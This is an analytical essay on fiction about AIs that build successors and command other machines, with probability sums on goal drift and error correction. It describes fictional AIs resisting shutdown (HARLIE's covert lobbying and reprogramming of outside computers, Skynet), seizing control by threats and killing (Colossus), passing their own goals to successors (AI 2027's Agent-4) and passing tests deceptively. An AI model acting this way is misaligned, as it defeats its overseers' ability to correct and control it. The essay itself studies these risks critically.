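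The total risk is lower if the machines get better at handing over. If the first handover has a 1 per cent chance of failure and the chance halves each time, the chances add up to no more than 2 per cent, however long the chain becomes. This may be the best defence of Asimov's story, since a cleverer designer should also be a more careful one. But its successor is cleverer too, and so harder to check. For example, F-2 was the best designer in the solar system when it made the ball, but it couldn't read the ball's mind.

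Other writers of the period imagined robots that forget their origins or fail to reproduce. Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a survey of early writing about machines that reproduce and evolve, describes Robert Moore Williams's "Robots Return" (1938), in which three robots come to Earth to find out where their ancestors came from and are surprised to learn that humans made them. The original robots had set out as companions to people escaping a dying Earth, but the people died on the way, and after thousands of years of robot generations, none of the robots remember that purpose. In Joseph Kelleam's "Rust" (1939), the robots that outlive humanity try to design and build more of their own kind before they corrode, but they fail.

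### The machine that designs for itself

HARLIE, the computer in David Gerrold's novel *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), has a more ordinary reason to design a greater machine: its owners are about to scrap it. Novotny (2019) summarises the plot in *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold*. A company builds HARLIE as the first self-aware, self-programming computer. Two directors want to switch it off and sell the parts, and they tell David Auberson, the psychologist in charge, to show that HARLIE can make a profit. Auberson passes this demand on to HARLIE.

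HARLIE takes him at his word and prints 180,000 feet of specifications for the G.O.D. (Graphic Omniscient Device) machine. The machine would give HARLIE access to all knowledge, letting it solve every problem and become a kind of god to humanity. HARLIE has also been connecting to computers outside the company and reprogramming them, and secretly writing to Stanley Kroft, the scientist whose discovery made HARLIE possible, who turns out to be a major shareholder. At the decisive meeting, Kroft bullies the board into approving the project. Auberson learns only afterwards that the new machine will be useful mainly to HARLIE.

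Auberson asked HARLIE for a profit, not a greater machine, and HARLIE chose a product that the company could use only by keeping HARLIE running. The G.O.D. machine would therefore be more powerful than HARLIE without replacing it. As far as Novotny's account goes, HARLIE doesn't expect the new machine to have purposes of its own, just as Lawrence didn't expect Prime Intellect's chips to have them. If HARLIE is right, the question of the machine's loyalty doesn't arise. But it may be hard to build a device that can find the answer to anything without building a mind, and if the G.O.D. machine had one, HARLIE would be in the same position as its directors.

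HARLIE starts a new line of work to preserve its separate existence, which is almost the reverse of Asimov's arrangement, where a Universal AC gives up its separate existence so that a better machine can continue the work. Both lead to a far more powerful machine, and an observer might not be able to tell the motive from the designs alone.

In Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979), a race of hyper-intelligent beings builds the computer Deep Thought to find the answer to life, the universe and everything. Before starting, Deep Thought tells them that it will eventually design a greater computer. After seven and a half million years, it announces that the answer is forty-two. When its makers complain, it points out that they never really knew what the question was. It offers to design a computer that can find the question, one so complex that living things will form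 part of its workings. That computer is the Earth, which has to run for ten million years. A construction fleet demolishes the Earth to make way for a bypass, five minutes before the program finishes.

Adams's joke raises a serious problem. Deep Thought is modest, has no wish to survive at anyone's expense, and passes the task on faithfully. The task is still muddled because its makers didn't know what they wanted, and a better computer can't fix that. They can check the successor only by running it for ten million years. Even then, they couldn't confirm that the Earth had found the right question, because many questions have the answer forty-two.

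### Why build a replacement at all?

Good left open whether a machine that could design a better one would choose to. That depends on what the machine cares about. If it cares only about getting some result, its own survival matters only as a means, and it should let itself be replaced by anything that would get the result more reliably. A machine that values its own existence has a reason to make tools but not rivals. A third kind might follow an order to build, as the machine on Dwranl did.

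Even a machine of the selfless kind has to worry about getting the successor wrong. Let *v* be how well things turn out, by its own standards, if it carries on alone. Let *V* be how well they turn out if it builds a successor that shares its purpose, and *W* how well if the successor doesn't. If the chance of a shared purpose is *p*, building gives an average result of *pV* + (1 − *p*)*W*. That is better than carrying on alone when

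*p* > (*v* − *W*)/(*V* − *W*).

Suppose the machine can achieve 10 units of whatever it values by itself, and a faithful successor can achieve 100. If an unfaithful successor would achieve nothing, the machine should build one whenever the probability that it will be faithful is above 10 per cent. If an unfaithful successor would do harm worth −100, the threshold rises to 55 per cent. If the machine could achieve 90 units by itself, the threshold would be 90 per cent even if an unfaithful successor would achieve nothing.

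By this reckoning, Campbell's machines were right to build F-1. The invaders were about to kill everyone, so *v* was very low and almost any gamble was worth taking. F-2's decision to build the ball is much harder to defend, because it expected to win without one and the ball could have destroyed everything. The Universal ACs can't succeed by staying as they are, because the universe will die unless something reverses entropy. But they have billions of years, so they should spend much of that time raising *p* before they build anything.

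Asimov's own answer is that the old machine doesn't really lose anything, since the new one absorbs it. This deals with self-interest if being absorbed counts as survival, but he leaves that vague. "Submerged" could mean that the old mind lives on inside the new one or that it ceases to exist. When human minds later merge with AC, each loses its identity "in a manner that was somehow not a loss but a gain", but "somehow" may not be enough of an explanation for a reader who isn't already convinced.

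Absorption is weaker evidence that the successor will want the same things. The new machine can have a complete record of what the old one knew and wanted without sharing those wants, just as a historian can know what a medieval king wanted without wanting it too. F-2 had all of F-1's memories when it decided that F-1 wasn't worth repairing. For absorption to carry the purpose across, as Asimov needs it to every time, the old machine's goals would have to keep guiding the new one, not just be stored in its memory.

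A designer could try to get around the problem by reading the successor's mind, but F-2 tried that and failed. It could also test the successor's behaviour, but a successor that knows about the test can behave well until it ends. Keeping the means to destroy the successor works only while the successor is weaker, which won't be long if the goal was to build something stronger. HARLIE's method of building a tool with no purpose of its own is probably the safest of these where it's possible. It also gives up the main benefit, because the older, less capable mind still has to tell the tool what to do.

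Machine designers have some advantages over human ones. A machine whose goals are written in its program might know them exactly and could copy them word for word into its successor. Human makers in fiction have had to put their intentions into words first, and the machines they build often don't follow them. Stanisław Lem's Golem XIV, for example, is a military supercomputer that takes no interest in war. But copying works best when the successor thinks much like its designer. Campbell's beings of force don't run on circuits, so an instruction written for circuits might mean nothing to them.

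An AI that can pass its goals on to a successor will pass on whatever goals it has, even if its human makers don't share them. In *AI 2027*, a system called Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals rather than those of the company that owns it. Agent-4 would consider this handover a success, but its makers would call it a failure. The first machine's goals therefore matter more as machines get better at passing their goals on.

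### What people can still check

In most of these stories, people stop understanding how the machines are designed long before the machines stop being helpful. In Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question", Multivac's attendants have only a vague idea of its general plan in 2061, when the chain of machines begins. By the time of the Microvac, a father has almost forgotten what the letters "ac" stand for. When his daughters cry because the stars will run down, he asks the machine how to turn them on again. It replies on a strip of film that it has insufficient data, but he tells the girls that it will take care of everything and destroys the strip. What he tells them turns out to be true, although he had no way of knowing it at the time.

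Unlike anyone in Asimov's fiction, HARLIE's directors have the complete design before anyone builds anything, but it runs to 180,000 feet of paper, or about 34 miles. A board can't read that much, and the people who could follow parts of it either admire HARLIE or are in touch with it privately. Having the full design doesn't help the directors much, because only HARLIE can understand all of it.

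Taylor and Dorin find that in the early works they survey, from the 1860s to the 1950s, only Čapek seriously considers how people might control machine reproduction. The humans in *R.U.R.* lock the formula for making robots in a safe, which works because the robots can't invent one themselves. Locking up a formula wouldn't stop a machine that could, which may be why writers who fully developed the idea of self-design gave their human characters so little to do.

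Satoshi Hase's novel *Beatless* (2012) is about people living with products that nobody can check. In the early twenty-second century, superintelligent computers make devices that humans cannot understand, which people call "red boxes". One of these computers, Higgins, belongs to a robotics company and has designed five humanoid robots, which escape from the company's laboratory. A robot named Lacia, one of the five, asks a teenage boy, Arato Endo, to become her owner and take legal responsibility for what she does. He agrees, although nobody can work out what Higgins made her for.

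Arato can judge Lacia only by her behavior, and Hase gives a reason to distrust that too. People respond to a human shape and voice as though a person were behind them, and the robots can use this response to steer what people do, which Hase calls "analog hacking". Lacia tells Arato that she has no soul, and he trusts her anyway.

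## Machines that build and command other machines

Higgins could build Lacia because its owner already ran a robotics laboratory. Most fictional AIs that create other AIs begin as programs on somebody else's hardware, so they need to gain control of a factory before they can command other machines.

### How a mind in a box gets a factory

The simplest way for an AI to gain command of other machines is to inherit ones that people have already automated. In James Cameron's *Terminator 2*, a terminator, one of the humanlike killing machines built by the AI Skynet, explains how the war will begin. Cyberdyne Systems becomes the largest supplier of military computers, which fly stealth bombers perfectly without crews. Congress then funds Skynet, which takes over strategic defence, including control of the weapons, from human officers on 4 August 1997. When Skynet becomes self-aware on 29 August,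 its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it launches missiles at Russia because it knows that Russia will fire back at the United States.

*The Terminator* (1984) leaves much of Skynet's supply chain unexplained. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, says that automated factories built the machines that hunted survivors. But factories need ore, fuel and spare parts, and Skynet's first act kills most of the people who supply them. Skynet keeps some prisoners alive to work, but the job Reese mentions is loading bodies.

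An AI that keeps its workforce alive has less of a problem. Colossus, for example, threatens people with its missiles to make them build what it designs. In Joss Whedon's film *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), the inventor Tony Stark intends Ultron to keep the peace, but Ultron decides that humanity is the threat to peace. He takes over Stark's robots, builds more in an abandoned weapons laboratory, and uses an alien sceptre to control the mind of Helen Cho, a scientist who can grow living tissue. Forced labour gives an AI skills it lacks, but only while the coercion works.

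Building in secret requires materials and privacy. In Philip K. Dick's novel *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), seventy nations hand government to a computer, Vulcan 3, after an atomic war. According to a Worlds Without End review, the computer sits in a stronghold deep under Switzerland that only one man can enter. This protects Vulcan 3 from saboteurs, but it also means that almost nobody can see what it is making. The back cover of the 1976 British edition calls the computer "self-servicing", so it presumably has tools and spare parts. Those may explain a few small devices, but they don't really explain a fleet of flying weapons.

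A patient AI can also acquire factories legally. In Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017), the player is an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips. It sells them, buys wire and machines with the money, and earns its owners' trust with gifts such as cures for cancer and male baldness. They give it more processors and memory as their trust grows. Eventually it releases a fleet of hypnotic drones and no longer needs the owners' trust. This is probably the most plausible of these routes, because the people involved get what they want at every stage before the last.

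### One brain and many bodies

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947) combines a legal takeover with the most complete system of command in any of these stories. In the small town of Two Rivers, Underhill sells household androids that are huge, obedient and not very bright. When dinner is late one evening, his own android clears away the untouched meal, and he has to repeat "Set-table" slowly, in the right pitch and rhythm, before it brings the plates back. Then a rival shop opens, selling small black "humanoids" whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm".

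A single brain, Humanoid Central, runs all the humanoids from a planet called Wing IV, supplying them with both power and orders. The humanoid in the shop greets Underhill by name, and so does one that has just climbed out of its shipping crate. The next day another explains that they read the business cards in his case and will now always know him. "The units you see are only the senses and limbs of our great brain," it says. Each humanoid has a serial number but no mind of its own, so it can't mutiny.

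Wing IV is 109 light-years from Two Rivers, so a humanoid that asked for instructions by radio would wait 218 years for the reply. It would need its own judgement, and then it might come to its own conclusions. Williamson avoids this problem with rhodomagnetism, an invented force that acts instantly at any distance. It weakens in proportion to distance, not to the square of distance, so at a thousand times the range it keeps a thousandth of its strength instead of a millionth. He also has to assume that one brain can attend to every household on many planets at once, whereas Prime Intellect ran short of capacity while treating a single patient.

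The humanoids take over Two Rivers by contract, without using force. They ask owners to assign their property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for service, and they deposit enough money at the bank to cover their debts. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his new humanoid has told him he needn't work. The trucking company signs itself over. The bank, impressed by the Institute's deposit, refuses Underhill another loan. Within a day he has almost no business left.

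Central's control over its bodies never fails. The humanoids are frightening because they keep the promise in their motto, which they call the Prime Directive. When Underhill says that he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, a humanoid tells him this is impossible. "Guard men from harm" overrides "obey" whenever an order involves risk, and nearly everything does, including driving a car. Humanoids operate on the brains of people who resist, to make them happy. The Libertarian Futurist Society's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”* interprets Williamson as looking at Asimov's well-meaning robots from another angle, rather than going back to the older theme of hostile ones. Asimov had published his Three Laws in the same magazine five years earlier.

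Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, invented the humanoids. His discovery of rhodomagnetism had led to a war that ruined Wing IV, so he built machines that would protect people and that no human could misuse. Now he can't change them either. He and Underhill build a device to attack Central from Two Rivers, but it fails. According to Writing Atlas' plot summary of *With Folded Hands*, the humanoids then treat Sledge in hospital and tell Underhill that a brain tumour had made the old man believe he was their creator. Sledge comes out with no memory of his former life and says he is happy, and Underhill goes home with nothing left to do.

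Because one brain runs all the humanoids, an enemy has only one thing to destroy but can find no allies among the machines. No humanoid ever doubts, leaks a secret or looks the other way, so the plot depends on a single shot at Wing IV. Williamson used the same target in *The Humanoids* (1949), in which a scientist and a girl who can teleport plan to go to Wing IV and change the Prime Directive at its source. By then the humanoids have almost finished a replacement brain that runs on a different force.

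### Weapons with limited minds

An AI commander that can't signal its servants instantly can build ones that each do one job and leave the thinking to the commander. Vulcan 3 does this because its human servants have failed it. Jason Dill, who heads the world government and feeds the computer its information, hides from it the existence of the Healers, a movement that wants to destroy it. Vulcan 3 notices the gap in its data and works out that someone is opposing it.

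*AI panopticon surveillance and dystopian worldmaking in Philip K. Dick’s Vulcan’s Hammer* (Kanjing He, 2025) describes how Vulcan 3 makes "hammers", mobile units that collect data so that it no longer depends on Dill, and later rewires them as weapons. Fantasy Literature's review, *Vulcan’s Hammer by Philip K. Dick*, describes the characters' confusion when flying weapons appear that belong to neither the government nor the rebels. The hammers barely count as subordinate AIs, and the plot never depends on a hammer's own goals. Vulcan 3 can trust them to report what they find because, unlike Dill, they have no reason to hide it.

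The disloyalty comes from a more capable machine, the older computer Vulcan 2, which deduces that its successor will have something like a living creature's drive to survive and secretly founds the Healers to bring it down. Vulcan 3 destroys Vulcan 2 but can't undo the movement. Kanjing He recounts that William Barris, the government's director for North America, leads the Healers to the lowest level of the building and plants the bomb that destroys Vulcan 3. Dick's biographer Lawrence Sutin, quoted by Fantasy Literature, calls the ending "a scene that defines anticlimax". The anticlimax seems partly a result of the system of command, because if the weapons only carry out orders, little can happen once someone reaches the machine that gives them.

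A terminator that Skynet sends back in time is decades away from its commander and can't ask for instructions. It has to find one person in a city, imitate voices and change its plans when they fail, so it needs to be intelligent. Skynet has to make sure that this intelligence doesn't make the terminator disloyal.

In the extended cut of *Terminator 2*, Skynet restricts its terminators' ability to learn. The resistance has captured a terminator, reprogrammed it and sent it back in time to protect John Connor, the boy who will grow up to lead the resistance. John asks whether it can learn things it wasn't programmed with. It replies that its processor can learn, but that Skynet sets a switch on the chip to "read-only" before sending a terminator out alone. John's mother, Sarah, observes that Skynet doesn't want its machines to do too much thinking. In the theatrical version, the terminator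 says only that it is a learning computer, and no one mentions the switch.

The switch is a sensible precaution. A terminator with a frozen memory can still use everything it already knows, but months among humans can't turn it into something else. Skynet freezes the memory of machines that work alone, which it can't watch. But such a machine also can't get better at its job in situations its makers didn't foresee, when it most needs to.

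Sarah and John have to take the chip out of the terminator's head to turn on its ability to learn. Sarah picks up a hammer to destroy the chip because she doesn't trust any terminator, but John stops her and they change the setting. By the end of the film, the terminator understands why people cry. It also disobeys John. It realizes that its chip could lead someone to build Skynet again, so it decides to let molten steel destroy it, even though John repeatedly orders it to stay. Whether this counts as disloyalty depends on how one describes its orders, since it disobeys John in order to complete the mission his older self gave it.

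The switch also doesn't stop the resistance from capturing a terminator and changing its instructions. Freezing a mind prevents it from drifting, but a machine that can't judge orders for itself has no reason to prefer Skynet's to anyone else's. The human victory in *Terminator 2* depends on this weakness, since John would almost certainly die early in the film without the captured machine.

Later films and comics in the series explore other ways of losing control. In *Terminator 3* (2003), Skynet has no central computer and runs on thousands of machines around the world, so the heroes can't stop it by destroying a single target. In the comic *The Terminator: Tempest*, the resistance destroys Skynet's master control, but Skynet's other installations go on fighting and, without a leader, can't surrender. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), a terminator kills John on the orders of a Skynet that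 no longer exists. With no further orders, the terminator slowly develops something like a conscience and begins sending Sarah warnings about other terminators.

### Offspring with minds of their own

The machines in the *Matrix* films have to give real responsibility to programs with their own minds. In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), a program called the Architect tells the hero, Neo, how he designed the simulated world in which most humans unknowingly live. His first version was perfect, and people's minds rejected it. A second, closer to human history, also failed. The Oracle, a program the machines had made to study the human psyche, solved the problem by discovering that nearly 99 per cent of people accept the simulation if they have a choice, even when they are barely aware of choosing.

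The Architect says he missed this because it took "a lesser mind, or perhaps a mind less bound by the parameters of perfection". This is about the best reason in these stories for making subordinates different from their commander, since a copy of the Architect would have failed in the same way. But a program that understands why people want choices may come to think they should have them, and the Oracle spends the films helping the rebels. The Wachowskis don't settle how much of this help was part of the machines' plan.

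The machines enforce obedience by threatening to delete programs. A program that has lost its purpose must either return to the machines' central computer to be deleted or hide inside the Matrix as an exile. The threat works on a program that fears losing its purpose, but it gives one that has already lost it a reason to flee. In *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), two married programs smuggle their daughter into the Matrix because she has no purpose and the machines would delete her.

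Agent Smith, a program that hunts rebels, shows how a loyal servant can become a worse threat than the enemy. In the first film, while interrogating Morpheus, he takes out the earpiece that links him to the other agents and confesses that he hates the Matrix and wants to leave. He is still doing his job, but he wants the rebels' secrets partly because he thinks destroying the rebels will set him free. Neo then destroys him. In the second film, Smith tells Neo that he knew he was supposed to accept deletion but felt "compelled to disobey". He can now also turn anyone he touches into another Smith.

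By the third film Smith has overwritten almost everyone in the Matrix, including the Oracle, and the machines can't stop him. Neo goes to the machines' city and offers to stop Smith in exchange for peace. He lets Smith overwrite him, which allows the machines to reach Smith through Neo's body and destroy every copy. Generations of human fighters couldn't win peace, but the machines agree to it because they have lost control of one of their own programs.

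Ultron loses control of his creation before he finishes it. Most of his robots are extra bodies for himself, somewhat like the humanoids, although he has no fixed centre and can escape through the internet into another body. He also wants a better body of living tissue and rare metal, so he uses the sceptre to make Helen Cho build one around its gem. His ally Wanda Maximoff, who can read minds, senses from the unfinished body that he plans to wipe out humanity, so she frees Cho from the sceptre's influence. Cho interrupts the transfer of his mind, and the Avengers steal the body.

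Stark then loads JARVIS, the AI that used to run his house and equipment, into it. The being who wakes, Vision, says he is neither Ultron nor JARVIS. He sides with the living, cuts Ultron off from the internet and destroys his last body. Until then, killing one Ultron had achieved very little because any survivor could start again. The film therefore ends with a hunt for every remaining body, while Williamson's story has a single shot at one brain.

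Vision is a poor example of a subordinate changing his mind, because he never served Ultron. Ultron intended the body for himself and needed to transfer his whole mind into it. This was a failed handover, as described in the previous section, and humans supplied the part of the mind that was missing.

### Clever enough to disagree

In these stories, a subordinate is more useful when it can handle situations that its commander didn't foresee, but the same ability lets it judge the commander's orders. Underhill's android lacks this ability, so it will never rebel, but it will also clear away a dinner that nobody has eaten. The Oracle can solve a problem that the Architect can't, and then use what she has learnt against him. GAIA, the AI that restores life to Earth in the game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), divides her work among subordinate functions and loses control of them once they have minds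 of their own.

Intelligence makes the rebel machines in these stories dangerous, but it doesn't by itself make them disloyal. Two minds with the same goal may argue about methods without either wanting to overthrow the other, and a good commander would want such arguments. To rebel, a subordinate also needs different goals, and in most of these stories those come from something other than its intelligence. Humans rewrite the terminator's orders, Neo somehow alters Smith when he destroys him, and Stark puts JARVIS into Vision.

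Keeping subordinates stupid isn't safe either, since an enemy can capture them and they may go on fighting a war that has lost its purpose. How much judgement a commander should give them depends on how far away the work is and how often it produces surprises. A subordinate that can get an answer in a second hardly needs judgement of its own, but it needs a lot when answers take years, and the commander then has to rely on the goals the subordinate left home with.

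Disloyal machines are probably more common in fiction than we would expect if an AI could build machines to obey it. A writer who has made an AI too powerful for people to beat needs a way for them to win, and a machine that defects from the AI is a convenient one. In *Terminator 2*, *The Matrix Revolutions* and *Age of Ultron*, humans survive largely because of a machine that the enemy made or meant to use, while Williamson's humans have no such help and lose.

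### Copies that drift

An AI's copies begin with the same goals as the original but may not keep them. In *Universal Paperclips*, an AI turns the whole Earth into paperclips and machinery, then launches probes that travel through space, build factories and make more probes. The player assigns each probe points of "trust" for abilities such as speed, exploration and self-replication. The game reports how many probes are lost to accidents and how many to value drift.

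The drifted probes no longer care about paperclips. They become hostile Drifters, and the player has to put some of the probes' trust into combat to fight them. More trust makes the probes more capable, but it also makes more of them drift. If the player wins, the Emperor of Drift sends a message explaining that the Drifters came from inside the player and offering exile in a new universe, where the work can begin again. A player who refuses takes apart the remaining probes, factories and computers and turns them into the last paperclips.

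The calculation for Asimov's chain of successors applies to copies too. If each copying keeps the goal intact with probability 0.999, a line in which each probe copies the one before it still has the goal with probability 0.99 after 10 copyings and 0.90 after 100. After 693 it falls below one half, and after 1,000 it is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A fleet can also grow by branching. If each probe builds two more and then wears out, there are 1,024 probes after ten generations. Each has a 99 per cent chance of having the right goal, so on average about ten have drifted. The AI that launched them can be fairly sure of any one probe but not of the whole fleet. Reaching that size takes 2,046 copyings, and the chance that none goes wrong is about 13 per cent.

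Even ten bad probes in a thousand can be a serious problem, because a Drifter doesn't need to use resources to make paperclips. If it uses those resources to reproduce instead, Drifters will multiply faster than loyal probes. If Drifters start as 1 per cent of the population and multiply 10 per cent faster in each generation, they will outnumber the loyal probes after 49 generations, even if no other probe ever drifts.

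Error correction can reduce the risk enormously. The simplest method is to give each probe three separate records of its goal. Before building the next probe, it compares them, and if one differs from the other two, it replaces that one. Two records now have to go wrong in the same copying for the goal to be lost. If each goes wrong independently with probability *p*, the chance of losing the majority is

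3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

With *p* at 0.001, the risk is about 3 in a million. Keeping two extra records makes it over 300 times smaller. The table shows the effect on a line of 1,000 copies.

| How the probes protect their goal | Chance that it survives 1,000 copyings |
|---|---|
| One record | 37% |
| Three records, with no repairs until the end | 31% |
| Three records, with repairs at every copying | 99.7% |
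| Five records, with repairs at every copying | 99.999% |
| Three records with repairs, but one error in ten hits all three at once | 90% |

Three records that are never repaired do worse than one, because by the end each is more likely to be wrong than right, and a majority vote is then wrong even more often. Spare records help only by making it possible to fix each error before a second one occurs.

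The last row is the more worrying one for a writer's AI, since the errors that matter in these stories tend to affect every record together. A cosmic ray might damage only one record, but a probe that reconsiders what its goal means will reinterpret all three in the same way, and they will still match. Campbell's Machine never lost its instruction to improve people's lives, but it changed its mind about what an improvement was. If the program that compares the records drifts, it may also start "correcting" good records to match a bad one.

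Error correction protects a mistaken goal just as effectively as a good one. Sledge made sure that nobody could ever turn the humanoids to a bad purpose. By the time he realised that the Prime Directive was itself the mistake, he had made it impossible for anyone, including himself, to correct it.

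## Endings in which the machine rules or destroys humanity

The humanoids do exactly what Sledge told them to do, and the mistake was in his instructions. In other stories the instruction sounds sensible, but the machine reaches harmful conclusions about what it requires. Most of these endings are easier to understand if we separate what the makers told the machine to do, how the machine interpreted it, and what happened as a result. This doesn't help with a few of them, because the machine's behaviour has little to do with its instructions.

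### Colossus

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the President of the United States of North America hands control of the country's nuclear weapons to a computer inside the Rocky Mountains. He is glad to be rid of the responsibility, but Charles Forbin, who led the project, has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power. Nobody can reverse the decision or reach the computer. In Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the computer has its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat.

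These precautions were reasonable. A deterrent works only if the enemy expects it to fire, and an enemy might hope to frighten or deceive a president. If Colossus had an off switch, someone could seize the switch, or lose their nerve and use it. But without one, the makers couldn't correct Colossus if its idea of keeping the peace differed from theirs.

Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and asks for a direct link to it. Both governments agree. In the film the two machines begin with simple arithmetic, such as 2 × 1 = 2, and quickly reach mathematics that no human can follow. The leaders fear for their military secrets and cut the link. When they refuse to restore it, each machine launches a missile at the other's country, and the leaders give in. In the novel the machines then destroy both missiles, but the explosions kill thousands of people. In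 the film Colossus stops the missile heading for Texas, while the other missile destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town. The American government tells the press that a test missile went off course, and the Soviet government blames a meteorite.

Forbin meets Guardian's designer to plan resistance. The machines decide they no longer need the designer and order his death, and Colossus puts Forbin under constant surveillance. Forbin pretends that a colleague, Cleo Markham, is his lover so that she can carry messages to his team. The team plans to disarm the missiles during routine maintenance, a process that would take three years in the film. The film's programmers also try to overload Colossus with a doctored test program, but it has them executed and names their replacements.

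Colossus notices the sabotage. In the novel it sets off a warhead that the engineers have tampered with and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. In the film it detonates one missile in each country during a worldwide broadcast. *Encounters with Emergent Deities* (Hipple, 2020), an essay on AI and religious awe, quotes the broadcast speech at length. Colossus, now merged with Guardian, calls itself the voice of World Control and offers "the peace of plenty and content, or the peace of unburied death". It says that its makers built it to prevent war, that it has done so, and that killing thousands to establish control will save millions later. It promises to solve famine, overpopulation and disease, and says that people will lose only "the emotion of pride". It tells Forbin that people will come to love it in time.

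The film ends with Forbin's answer, "Never!" In the novel, Forbin gives the same answer just after begging Colossus to kill him, but Jones then ends the book with "Never?"

Colossus also orders people to build a larger machine that will take over its work. The site is the Isle of Wight, off the south coast of England, in the novel and Crete in the film. The inhabitants, half a million of them in the film, have to leave.

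The American government wanted protection from the Soviet Union, but it built Colossus to prevent war, which is a different goal. A machine defending one country would be unlikely to merge with the enemy's defences, but merging helps prevent war because it removes the most dangerous pair of opponents. People could still start a war, so Colossus governs them.

Colossus rules humanity by the method its makers designed it to use against the Soviet Union, which is to make threats that it will certainly carry out. It needn't be angry when it kills people to show that it won't tolerate interference.

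The killing also makes sense as arithmetic. Suppose that Colossus kills 10,000 people as a warning, and that a nuclear war would kill 100 million. If Colossus counts only deaths, the warning is worthwhile as soon as it lowers the chance of that war by more than one in 10,000. Freedom doesn't appear in the calculation at all. To include it, the makers would have had to tell Colossus to minimise something like

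*D* + *wL*,

where *D* is the expected number of deaths, *L* is the amount of freedom that people lose, and *w* is the number of deaths that one unit of lost freedom is as bad as. If *w* is zero, Colossus should accept any loss of freedom for the slightest gain in safety. If *w* is above zero, it should stop once a further unit of restriction would save fewer than *w* lives. Nobody knows how to measure *L*, or what *w* should be, but leaving them out amounts to setting *w* at zero. Forbin's team never had to think about this while they regarded Colossus as a weapon.

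### What the sequels make of its rule

*The Fall of Colossus* (1974) begins five years later, with the new machine running on the Isle of Wight. It has abolished war and poverty, as its predecessor promised. Audiences watch replica First World War battleships fight each other, and these battles have replaced most sport and the rivalry between nations. Colossus also has a secret police force, and the penalty for acting against the machine is decapitation. A growing movement, the Sect, worships Colossus as a god.

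Forbin is now Colossus's Director of Staff. He despises the Sect but has accepted the machine's rule. Cleo, now his wife, belongs to a secret Fellowship that wants to destroy it. After the Sect arrests her, Colossus sends her to a centre on Tahiti, where it studies human emotion by subjecting prisoners to a re-enactment of the Roman legend of the rape of the Sabine women.

The experiments could follow from the original instruction to prevent war, even though they seem far removed from it. A machine that has to govern people needs to predict them, which requires understanding their emotions, and the instruction set no limit on what Colossus might do to carry it out.

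Cleo's arrest turns Forbin against Colossus. The Fellowship has received radio messages from Mars that offer help, and Forbin collects a mathematical problem that is supposed to destroy the machine. The problem works, and as Colossus breaks down, it tries to warn him about a threat from space that it was preparing to meet. Edward Blake, the Fellowship's leader, immediately uses the automated battleships to threaten the world's capitals and take power. Then the approaching Martians transmit a message telling Forbin not to restart Colossus.

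In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians explain that they need half of Earth's oxygen to shield themselves from the radiation of the Crab Nebula. Taking it will kill nearly a quarter of humanity. Forbin and a humbled Blake decide to restart the original Colossus in its mountain. It examines the facts and advises them to let the Martians go ahead, because this is best for humanity in the long run. Forbin instead uses the battleships to destroy the Martians' machinery and dies in the attack. Colossus then negotiates a compromise it has meanwhile thought of. The Martians will take the oxygen slowly, and in return humanity can move to Mars under Colossus's guidance when the Sun swells and destroys the Earth.

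Jones ends the trilogy with the machine back in charge and very useful. His case for the machine isn't entirely fair, since he had to invent an invasion that people couldn't handle and a human rival who became a tyrant within minutes. But the machine is no gentler, and its first advice is to let a quarter of humanity die for the sake of the future, by the same reasoning as in the film's closing speech.

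### The machine that hates

Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) also starts with military computers. The United States, the Soviet Union and China are fighting a third world war that has become too complicated for people to run, so each builds a vast underground machine to direct its weapons and troops. The American one becomes conscious and absorbs the other two. It calls itself AM, as in "I think, therefore I am", and kills everyone on Earth except four men and a woman.

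AM keeps these five alive for 109 years to torture them. It alters their bodies and minds, stops them from ageing, half starves them and prevents them from killing themselves. One of them becomes convinced that there is canned food in some distant ice caves, and they make a terrible journey to reach it. The cans are there, but the group has nothing to open them with. In the violence that follows, the narrator, Ted, realises that AM may not be quick enough to stop them from killing each other. He and the woman, Ellen, kill the other three with icicles, and then he kills her. AM can't bring them back. It turns Ted into a soft, slow creature without a mouth and distorts his sense of time, so that he will suffer for as long as possible.

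AM's instruction explains very little of its behavior. AM can kill people because its makers built it to fight a war, but with everyone else dead the war is over, and keeping five immortal prisoners serves no military purpose. Ted thinks AM hates people because they gave it immense powers but no way to move freely or create anything. He isn't the most reliable witness, since AM has altered his mind and he believes that it hasn't. However, Ellison gave much the same explanation and compared AM to "the unloved child of a family".

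It's hard to see why a computer built to direct troops would mind being unable to move. People mind because their bodies evolved to move, and AM has no such history. Ellison doesn't explain where AM got the wish to move, and without that wish it would have no frustration and nothing to avenge. The story works much better as a portrait of hatred than as an account of how a machine might come to hate. AM depends on its victims to occupy it, and when Ted kills the others, it loses four of the five.

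AM is also a marginal example of an AI that creates other AIs. It absorbs its rivals and makes monsters, including a bird whose wings raise hurricanes, but it doesn't design a successor or command other thinking machines.

### Harvesting civilizations to save them

BioWare's *Mass Effect* games (2007–2012) feature an AI that creates other AIs, although players learn this only near the end. The Reapers are enormous intelligent starships. Every 50,000 years they come out of the space between galaxies and destroy every advanced civilization. They have left a space station, the Citadel, and a network of devices for travelling between stars. Each new civilization finds the network, builds its technology around it and usually puts its government on the Citadel, through which the Reapers enter the galaxy.

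*Leviathan*, an add-on to the third game, explains how this began. More than a billion years ago, a species called the Leviathans dominated the galaxy. The species they ruled kept building machines that destroyed their makers. The Leviathans created an AI, the Catalyst, to solve the problem and preserve organic life at any cost. It concluded that living beings and machines would always end up at war. Starting with the Leviathans, it took each civilization at its peak, before that civilization's machines could destroy it, and turned its genetic material into a new Reaper that could last forever.

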